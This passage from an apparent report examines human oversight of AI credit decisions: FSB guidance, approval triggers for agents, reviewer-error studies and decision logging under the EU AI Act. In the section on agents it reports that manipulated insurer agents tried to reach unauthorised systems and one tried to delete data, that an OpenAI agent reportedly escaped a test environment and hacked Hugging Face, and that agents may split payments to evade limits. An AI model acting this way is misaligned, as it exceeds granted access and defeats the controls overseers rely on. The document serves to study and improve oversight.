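The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, comes closest to naming this condition. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) describes oversight as meaningful if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It recommends measuring reviewers on the quality of their decisions and checking whether they oversee the system effectively. It also recommends that the staff who monitor a system in use not be the people who designed it.

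If one condition is missing, the others may be worth very little. If our reviewer had an hour for each file and excellent training but no power to approve anyone who scores below 580, the lender would be paying for reading that could not change the outcome for those applicants. A senior manager who can approve anyone but never opens the bank statements has no basis for disagreeing with the score. Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions may miss errors, and that is a question for experiments rather than legal definitions.

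### Where to put the person

A lender can have someone decide every case, review exceptions, check a sample afterwards or hear appeals. The cost depends on how many cases reach a person and how long each takes. Suppose 3,000 of our lender's applicants score below 580 each month, 1,000 of them score between 500 and 580, and 90 of those refused would appeal.

| What the person does | Files a month | Minutes per file | Hours a month |
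|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case below 580 | 3,000 | 15 | 750 |
| Decides cases between 500 and 580 | 1,000 | 15 | 250 |
| Checks a sample of refusals afterwards | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Hears appeals | 90 | 60 | 90 |

Most people use "human in the loop" to mean that a person decides every case. The FSB's draft recommends this arrangement when accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. It is the only one of the four in which a person decides the case of everyone below the threshold. It is also the most expensive. A lender that cuts the time per case from 15 minutes to two will save 650 hours a month, but its staff may end up signing off cases without judging them.

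Reviewing only exceptions concentrates human effort on doubtful cases. The FSB's draft calls this a "human on the loop" and gives the example of a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and passes frustrated customers to staff. Here, our applicant's 520 would go to a reviewer, but the machine alone would refuse someone with 480, and the lender would have to give that person the rights that come with an automated decision. The larger weakness is that the model determines which files people see. If it gives a creditworthy applicant 430 because it misread a salary, the applicant will be refused without anyone checking the file.

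A lender can add other triggers that don't depend on the score, such as a mismatch between the stated income and the payslip. This would catch the misread salary, as long as the software that checks for mismatches doesn't misread it in the same way.

Checking a sample afterwards mainly helps find faults in the system. If 2% of the 3,000 refusals are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of the 60 mistakes. Four similar mistakes may expose a fault in the model, but the other 56 applicants gain nothing unless the lender looks for them. Sampling also comes too late to count as involvement in the original decisions.

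Appeals give a human reviewer the most time with each file. In the table, spending an hour on each appeal takes less time in total than the 100 hours needed to spend two minutes on everyone the lender might refuse. The applicant can also supply facts the model didn't have, such as a letter from a new employer. The FSB's draft lists appeals, under the name "contestability", as a form of human oversight, and the safeguards in the GDPR and UK law work in much the same way.

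Not everyone who is wrongly refused will appeal. People need to know that they can, and they need a reason to think the refusal was wrong, which depends partly on the quality of the refusal letter. Applicants who have little time or find official letters hard to read are likely to appeal less often, even when the mistake is obvious. An appeals desk therefore works better alongside a random sample than alone, because the sample includes people who would never have complained.

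The arrangements can also use AI. In what the FSB's draft calls "AI in the loop", software monitors for problems and people respond to its alerts. According to the draft, firms may need this as they use AI in more places. A reviewer at our lender who reads one file at a time would not notice if refusals of people under 25 doubled, but software could compare each month's refusals with the previous month's and alert the head of lending.

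### Approval triggers for agents

An AI agent makes it harder to decide where a person should be involved, because it takes many small steps before reaching a decision. Suppose our lender has an agent handle a whole application. The agent requests missing documents, orders a credit file, enters the figures, runs the scoring model and writes to the applicant. The agent would save little work if a person had to approve every step, but if a person saw only the last one, an earlier step could already have settled the outcome, for instance by entering the wrong income.

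In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB recommends that firms oversee higher-risk uses more intensively and set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that firms can adapt it to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

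The June draft already suggested two kinds of trigger, high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. For payments, it suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. Our lender's rules might look like this:

| The agent's action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Asking the applicant for a missing payslip | Allowed |
| Ordering the applicant's credit file | Allowed once per application |
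| Correcting an income figure from a payslip | Allowed, and staff check a sample |
| Refusing a loan, or closing an application as incomplete | One person must approve |
| Approving a loan above $10,000 | Two people must approve |
| Opening the file of someone who hasn't applied, or changing the threshold of 580 | Never allowed |

A lender could easily leave out the fourth rule. If it thinks of risk as money it could lose, it will set triggers for large loans and payments. Refusing our applicant costs it almost nothing, so a trigger based on value would never apply. Closing an application as incomplete seems even more harmless, but it also leaves the applicant without a loan. If the lender wants a person involved at the point of decision, it has to set triggers by the effect on the applicant as well as the amount.

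A trigger based on value can also fail when the agent splits one large transaction into several small ones. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because smaller payments may be the quickest way to finish the task. The lender should therefore apply the limit to each customer's daily total.

Limits on authority restrict what the agent can do, with or without approval. The draft applies the security principle of "least privilege" to agents, giving each one only the permissions it needs for its task. According to 葉's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the final report, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, the FSB has extended this into a principle of "least agency" and wants every agent to have a unique identifier, so that firms can tell its actions from those of human users. JPMorgan Chase, in its response to the FSB's consultation, lists similar controls for its own agents,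 including delegated authority, least-privilege access, escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions and ways for people to override the agent.

These limits have to be enforced outside the agent. A model may not follow an instruction such as "never open other customers' files", but a database that rejects the request will work whatever the model generates. In a case study that DIGIT describes in the final report, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Reuters also mentions that an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

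In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped that idea from the final guidance and instead warned firms that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

The change is an improvement, although comparing agents with employees was useful for some purposes, since both need an identity, a defined job and a spending limit. A bank raises a loan officer's limit after years of sensible lending because it assumes the officer's judgement will stay much the same. An agent's record is weaker evidence of how it will behave, because its supplier may replace the underlying model overnight. A faulty agent may also be handling every application at once, so its mistakes could affect far more applications than one loan officer's would.

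Approval triggers depend on the same five conditions as any other review. Someone who receives 400 requests a day from the agent, each with a one-line summary the agent wrote, is in much the same position as Uber's risk team. The FSB's draft recommends looking at the pattern of responses and investigating when people approve everything without changes, or when their overrides suggest the agent is consistently off course. Setting fewer triggers and making the agent attach the underlying documents would probably improve each approval more than training people to concentrate harder.

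### Accountability without a person in every loop

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider overall accountability more important than checking individual outputs. On this view, human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and a firm should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have before it used AI.

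Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra at the end of June that the Bank's frameworks were not built for autonomous agents. She said that relying on a person in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). She gave the pace of change as a reason for urgency, noting that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024 (Breeden, 2026).

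Firms had raised the same difficulty with the Bank in February. Members of its AI consortium expected the human in the loop to come under more strain as firms adopt agents and move them from back-office work to markets. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, as well as its outputs.

There is a good argument for the officials' view. A reviewer who reads one file at a time can't see that the lender refuses too many young people, and usually can't change the threshold, hire more reviewers or withdraw the model. The head of lending can do all of these. If the lender instead treats each reviewer as the safeguard, it may blame a junior employee who has two minutes per file for a fault in the model.

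The counterargument is that accountability may be all that remains of human oversight. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that if firms keep the term "human oversight" without a working mechanism behind it, the risk moves to whatever replaces that mechanism, whether coded limits, AI that monitors other AI, or unexamined autonomy. The FSB's draft accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring but insists that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. This establishes who is to blame but doesn't ensure that the accountable person would learn of a problem in time to act.

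Accountability for a process also can't replace the rights of the person affected. The GDPR lets our applicant ask for human intervention in an automated refusal, and the lender can't meet that request by saying that the head of lending is responsible for all refusals. Someone has to review the application and be able to reverse the refusal.

The two positions mostly concern different outputs, so they conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. A bank's generative AI may produce thousands of summaries, drafts and search results a day, few of which change anything for a customer. Requiring a person to approve each one would waste time, and the approvals would soon become automatic. A refusal, however, is a single decision that harms an identifiable person if it is wrong. Burges Salmon (2026), a law firm, quotes the chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority as wanting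 clear accountability for outcomes and "the right human oversight", which would allow firms to treat the two kinds of output differently.

For our lender, that could mean letting the agent request payslips without supervision, making the head of lending answer for the whole process, and having a person with enough time and authority handle refusals. If the lender can't afford to do this for every refusal, it would be better to describe the rest as automated and offer those applicants a properly staffed appeal than to have someone confirm 200 refusals a day.

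## How well human reviewers catch errors

Even a reviewer who has the information, competence, time and authority to change a decision can change it for the worse. In an invented example, our lender's model makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers check them all. They correct 40% of the wrong decisions, which removes 200 errors, but they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285. The lender ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than without the review.

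These reviewers are about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides cancels out the benefit of the errors they catch.

For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

where *e* is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of right decisions that they overturn. In other words, more than half of all overrides have to be right. In our example, only 200 out of 485 are.

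The same reviewers would be useful with a worse model. With a model that got 1,000 decisions wrong, they would remove 400 errors and add 270. With one that got only 100 wrong, they would remove 40 and add 297. A lender that upgrades its model should therefore check whether its reviewers still remove more errors than they add.

A simple count gives every error equal weight. If the 200 corrected errors were refusals of people who would have repaid, and the 285 new ones were loans that went bad, the lender and its applicants might disagree about whether the review was worthwhile.

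In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and only about a third of those overrides were right. Their final accuracy was about 64%, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's advice. This was an online experiment, and a car dealer might have been more accurate.

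### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as our reviewer does.

Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but scored 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

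In one of the pooled studies, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

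Most of those experiments predate current language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The older finding seems to hold for generative AI, although the second comparison rests on only 54 experiments.

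The 2026 analysis also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. It makes sense for our lender, though. If the model predicts repayment better than the staff do, a reviewer who rejudges the same figures will probably make the predictions worse. A reviewer who phones an employer, or reads a letter about payments missed during a hospital stay, adds facts that the model doesn't have.

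### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures may not apply in a working clinic.

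A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so part of this gap may come from the second group lacking correct advice on those three cases, rather than from being misled by the errors.

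In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more errors than those who saw none, whatever form the suggestion took. When shown only the AI's wrong answer, experienced tutors were wrong on 66% of questions and lay participants on about 76%. As with the radiologists, experts made fewer errors but still made many.

People may copy AI less in ordinary work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who hadn't. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

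A better AI may also make its reviewers worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older study of recruitment, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. In the formula, *c* falls along with *e*, and both changes make review harder to justify.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

The largest experiment on lending and hiring tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed addition test and played a game about returning borrowed money. The professionals earned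 more if the people they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

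The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this tendency, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with AI as without it. A lender's decisions could therefore be biased even if its reviewers often disagree with a biased model.

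In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

Other recruiters may be easier to sway. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview and tended to reproduce the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations. The two experiments differ in how closely people followed the AI, but in both, biased advice led to biased choices.

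### Whether explanations help

In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis, however, found larger gains over people working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation.

The used-car experiment suggests how to reconcile these results. Participants accepted right advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time) than without (69.9%). They overrode wrong advice about as often either way (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without), and that difference could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Accuracy rose because people agreed more with an AI that was usually right. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't show that reviewers are better at catching errors.

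Other experiments are less encouraging. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) links explanation interfaces to better understanding and more trust, but also to more over-reliance. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove this harm. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a small parole experiment with 48 people, in which showing participants the AI's bias made their decisions fairer but didn't significantly reduce automation bias.

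*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation such as "Debts −55, history −25" doesn't help our reviewer notice that someone mistyped the applicant's debts, but a link to the bank statement with the figure highlighted probably would.

### Green's case against oversight rules

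Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. In Green's view, most of the evidence suggests they can't. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overrode risk scores, but often to detain people the tool had recommended releasing.

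Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to check an algorithm's predictions when the organisation adopted it because it predicts better than they do, since checking a prediction is harder than making one.

Green argues that oversight rules fail to help and also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to use. If an algorithm needs so many overrides that nobody would trust it alone, the organisation should improve it or stop using it. Oversight rules also shift blame onto the people using the system. After police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

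Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. A private lender doesn't answer to voters, but it could still run the experiments.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, think that oversight can be made to work, but accept that it fails easily and that poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with the AI to get better results than either the person or the AI would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' main test is of the last, which is the most demanding. Our lender's staff might be able to process applications by hand during a breakdown and still fail that test. Gaube and colleagues also want separate layers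 of oversight for single outputs, the system as a whole and compliance with the rules.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says an effective overseer needs the power to change things, knowledge of what to do and when, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight because its overall record is mixed.

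Some people value human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together* connects it with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. An applicant may well want a person to listen to them even if the decision stays the same. That is a good argument for a properly staffed appeals desk, but a weaker one for a reviewer the applicant never meets.

The replies are convincing against the view that oversight can't work, but Green's position is more moderate, since it leaves room for improvement and calls for tests before use. The replies address blame less well. Better training and screens may help a reviewer catch more errors, but they don't stop a manager from holding the reviewer responsible for a model the manager chose.

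### What might improve a review

Green cites experiments in which reviewers made better decisions when they recorded their own view before seeing the AI's. Mishra and colleagues note that measures of this kind reduce over-reliance but take more effort. Even then, the reviewer may not improve on the AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

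If the lender stores the early view, it can also count how often a reviewer's change of mind turns out to be a mistake, for example a change from approving our applicant to refusing after seeing 520. If checking every file costs too much, the lender could check a random sample.

The lender can measure error detection directly with seeded test cases, mixing files with known errors, such as a misread salary, into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. Fictitious applicants or copies of closed files are safest because a missed error then harms nobody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in training too. Training alone is probably not enough, given how the doctors in Pakistan performed after 20 hours of it.

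The lender also has to plant files that the model got right, and it needs many more of these. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%, which is precise enough to be useful. If they wrongly overturn nine of 300 correct files, their true error rate on such files could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%. With the figures we started from, review stops helping once that rate reaches 2.1%, so even 300 files wouldn't be enough to tell whether review helps.

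The evidence for setting a minimum review time per file is mostly indirect. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight suffers when reviewers have too little time to look at the information or when productivity targets reward quick acceptance. A minimum would prevent reviewers from approving a file in ten seconds, but they could still open it and wait for the timer to run out, so it is better to lower the daily quota as well.

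The effect of a second reader depends on how the lender combines the two opinions. Suppose both have the abilities of our original reviewers and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer decides | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Either of two reviewers can overturn | 320 | 561 | 741 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 80 | 9 | 429 |

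Requiring two reviewers to agree makes review helpful rather than harmful, but most of the model's errors remain. The benefit would be smaller with real reviewers, because they tend to find the same files difficult and the score may sway them both. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they also found a risk that each of two overseers would leave responsibility to the other.

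People can mistake agreement for confirmation even when the sources aren't independent. In the used-car experiment, some participants could see two assessments from the same AI model, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25%, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases.

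The second reader can also be another AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 doctors, planted errors in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is one of the few remedies whose effect has been tested with a recent model, though the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the traffic light.

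### Why the override rate isn't enough

The easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the rate says little about judgement. Here are four teams reviewing the same 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong:

| Team | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors left |
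|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Overrides at random | 485 | 24 | 461 | 937 |
| Our original reviewers | 485 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Much better reviewers | 485 | 400 | 85 | 185 |

An override rate does not show how well reviewers catch errors. Three of the teams have the same rate of just under 5%, and one of them is choosing files at random. A low rate can mean that reviewers miss errors or that the model makes few. If the model made just 50 mistakes, even perfect reviewers would override only 0.5% of the decisions. A high rate can come from careful reading or, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, from people following their own preferences. A target for overrides would make the rate even less informative, since the quickest way to meet it is to pick files at random.

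*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends measuring decision time, the correction rate and the severity of errors, and comparing reviewers with people who haven't seen the AI's output. It also suggests checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups than for others.

Our lender can also use repayment records. If applicants whom reviewers approved despite a score below 580 default far more often than those who scored just above it, the reviewers are probably too generous. The lender has no repayments to check for the refusals that reviewers confirmed. It could test those decisions only by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and accepting that some won't repay.

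## The record needed to reconstruct a decision

A lender needs a record of its reviewers' decisions to compare them with later repayments and to answer complaints. Suppose the lender refused our applicant on 3 March and the letter asking why arrives on 10 August. By then the lender may have replaced the model, and the reviewer is unlikely to remember the file.

AEPROSER, a Spanish outsourcing association, commented on the Financial Stability Board's draft practices. Its *Response to Consultation* calls the ability to recover a decision "reconstructibility" and treats it as separate from explainability.

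### A sample record

In this version of the case, a language model summarises the applicant's documents for the reviewer, and a separate scoring model produces the 520. A full decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for application 4471 |
|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Income $2,400 a month (February payslip); debt payments $1,080 a month (bank statements); oldest account 14 months, five applications in six months (credit file of 3 March); copies of all documents |
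| Scoring model | Version 3.2 |
| Language model and prompt | Supplier's model, with its exact version; summary prompt, version 7 |
| Retrieved documents | Section 4 of the lending policy, January edition |
| Configuration | Software fills blank fields with the average |
| Output | 22% estimated chance of default; full text of the summary |
| Later processing | Conversion table 2 turns 22% into a score of 520 |
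| Threshold | 580, in force since 1 February |
| Reasons for the score | Shapley values against barely approved applicants: credit history −30, recent applications −20, debts −10 |
| Reviewer | Employee 208, who may approve loans at any score |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, reasons and summary; opened the credit file but not the bank statements |
| Action | Confirmed the refusal at 14:32 |
| Reviewer's reasons | Written at 14:31: "Only 14 months of history and five recent applications. Nothing in the file makes up for it." |
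| Letter | Copy of the refusal sent on 4 March |

The retrieved documents are passages that software looks up and gives to the language model along with the prompt. The record needs a separate field for them because the software may find different passages next month. The recorded reasons have to include the comparison group because debts could become the main reason if a different group were used.

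The consulting firm RGP asked the Board to specify what firms must retain. Its *Response to Consultation* lists model versions, data sources, retrieved information, tool calls, approvals, overrides, testing results and incidents. These items would cover much of the table, though the list omits thresholds and the reviewer's reasons.

### Removing one field at a time

| If the lender hadn't kept | Nobody could tell in August |
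|---|---|
| Sources of the inputs | Whether a wrong figure came from the applicant, the credit agency or the lender's own typing |
| Scoring model version | Whether a fault that engineers later found in version 3.2 affected this applicant |
| Language model and prompt | Whether the summary left out the covering letter because the prompt told the model to ignore it |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the summary relied on an outdated lending policy |
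| Configuration | Whether an income figure was the applicant's own or an average |
| Output | What the reviewer was agreeing with |
| Later processing | Whether the model or the conversion table caused a wrong score |
| Threshold | Whether 520 was a failing score on 3 March |
| Reasons for the score | Whether the letter gave the main reasons that the lender had calculated |
| Reviewer | Whether the person had the authority to approve the loan |
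| What the reviewer saw | Whether anyone had looked beyond the score |
| Action | Whether a person confirmed the refusal or the system issued it alone |
| Reviewer's reasons | Why the reviewer agreed with the score |
| Letter | What the lender had told the applicant |

A copy of a source is more useful than a label naming it. Suppose four of the five credit applications belonged to someone with a similar name, and the agency corrected its file in April. If the lender had stored only the number five, its staff would order a new file in August, find one application, and be unable to tell whether the agency had reported wrongly or the lender had mistyped. A copy of the March file would show which of them made the mistake.

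Ordinary system logs are weakest at documenting the human reviewer's part in a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It instead wants evidence that includes who the reviewer was, what authority they had, what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated.

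Devin (2026) argues in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices* that an approval recorded without its basis shouldn't count as evidence that anyone tested the output. Much the same gap in evidence was decisive in Uber's case in Amsterdam. Our lender could record the click at 14:32 perfectly and still be unable to show that anyone reviewed the decision.

### Replaying a decision and proving it

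An engineer can replay the scoring model's part of the decision by running the stored inputs through version 3.2 again. This checks the record and lets the lender test what would have changed the result in March. The engineer has to use the inputs exactly as the model received them. By August the applicant's oldest account is 19 months old, so a replay with a fresh credit file could produce a different score even if the record is correct.

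Replaying a language model is much less reliable. The supplier may have withdrawn the version, and Jankov and Piernot point out that even an unchanged model can behave differently as its inputs and the software around it change. In our earlier example, a language model recommended refusal in 18 out of 20 runs on the same file. A single replay would therefore produce an approval about one time in ten, even if the lender's record of a refusal was accurate. If 20 replays in August all recommended refusal, that still wouldn't prove that the model had recommended refusal in March.

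So the lender has to save the output on the day as evidence of what the model did, since a replay is only evidence of how it tends to behave. Devin's standard is realistic for a lender that rents its model, because firms don't have to reproduce the model's internal workings, only show why relying on its output was justified at the point of decision, given what they knew then.

Once the supplier withdraws the model, though, the lender can no longer run matched pairs through it to find out whether the tone of a covering letter changed the recommendation. It can run those tests only while the model is available, which usually means before anyone has complained.

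### Reasons written before the complaint

If the reviewer had left the reasons blank, the lender could still ask for them in August. By then, at 15 minutes a file, the reviewer would have handled about 3,000 other applications since March and would know what the applicant had complained about. The answer might be a sensible justification for the refusal, but it would be poor evidence of what the reviewer was thinking at 14:31.

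The lender can reconstruct the scoring model's reasons later, however, if it has kept the inputs, the model and the comparison group. Shapley values calculated in August would be the same −30, −20 and −10. American law allows time for this, because a lender that gives reasons only on request may have up to 90 days after the notice to provide them. When the refusal rests partly on human judgement, the reviewer should have recorded that part on the day of the decision.

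Reasons written at the time of the decision can also be worthless, because a hurried reviewer may paste the same sentence into every file or copy the language model's summary. Searching for repeated text would help the lender find only the most obvious cases.

Staff should correct a record by adding a dated entry instead of changing the old one. A tamper-evident log can show whether they did. For each entry, software computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone later rewrote a reviewer's reasons, that entry's hash would change and no longer match the one used to compute the next entry's hash.

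The lender runs the log, so it could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. To rule this out, it can regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. Even then, the log shows only that nobody has altered the entries since. It can't show that the entries were true or that they included every event.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main rules on logs are in Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26(6), which for credit scoring apply from December 2027.

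*Article 12*, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where it must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such explicit rule requiring a credit-scoring log to identify the person who confirmed our applicant's refusal.

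Engineers have to work out the rest. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends a log of each time the model produces an output, dataset identifiers, and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how they built the model. These would help fill in the top half of our sample record but wouldn't capture what the reviewer read.

*prEN 18229-1*, a draft on logging from the European standards body CEN, makes this limit clearer. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Our lender could show that version 3.2 was working normally on 3 March and still have nothing useful to tell the applicant.

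Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. These instructions would help our lender read a log entry, but they cover the system in general and don't give the lender a right to every entry the supplier holds about application 4471.

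Articles 19 and 26(6) set nearly identical retention rules, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* show. Both providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

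Six months is a short time for a dispute. A lender that relied on the minimum could delete the logs of our refusal in early September, less than a month after the letter arrived. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

The words "under its control" leave another gap. The company that runs the language model may be the only one that knows which version wrote the summary. If that company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, neither retention rule clearly applies to it.

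### Logging standards

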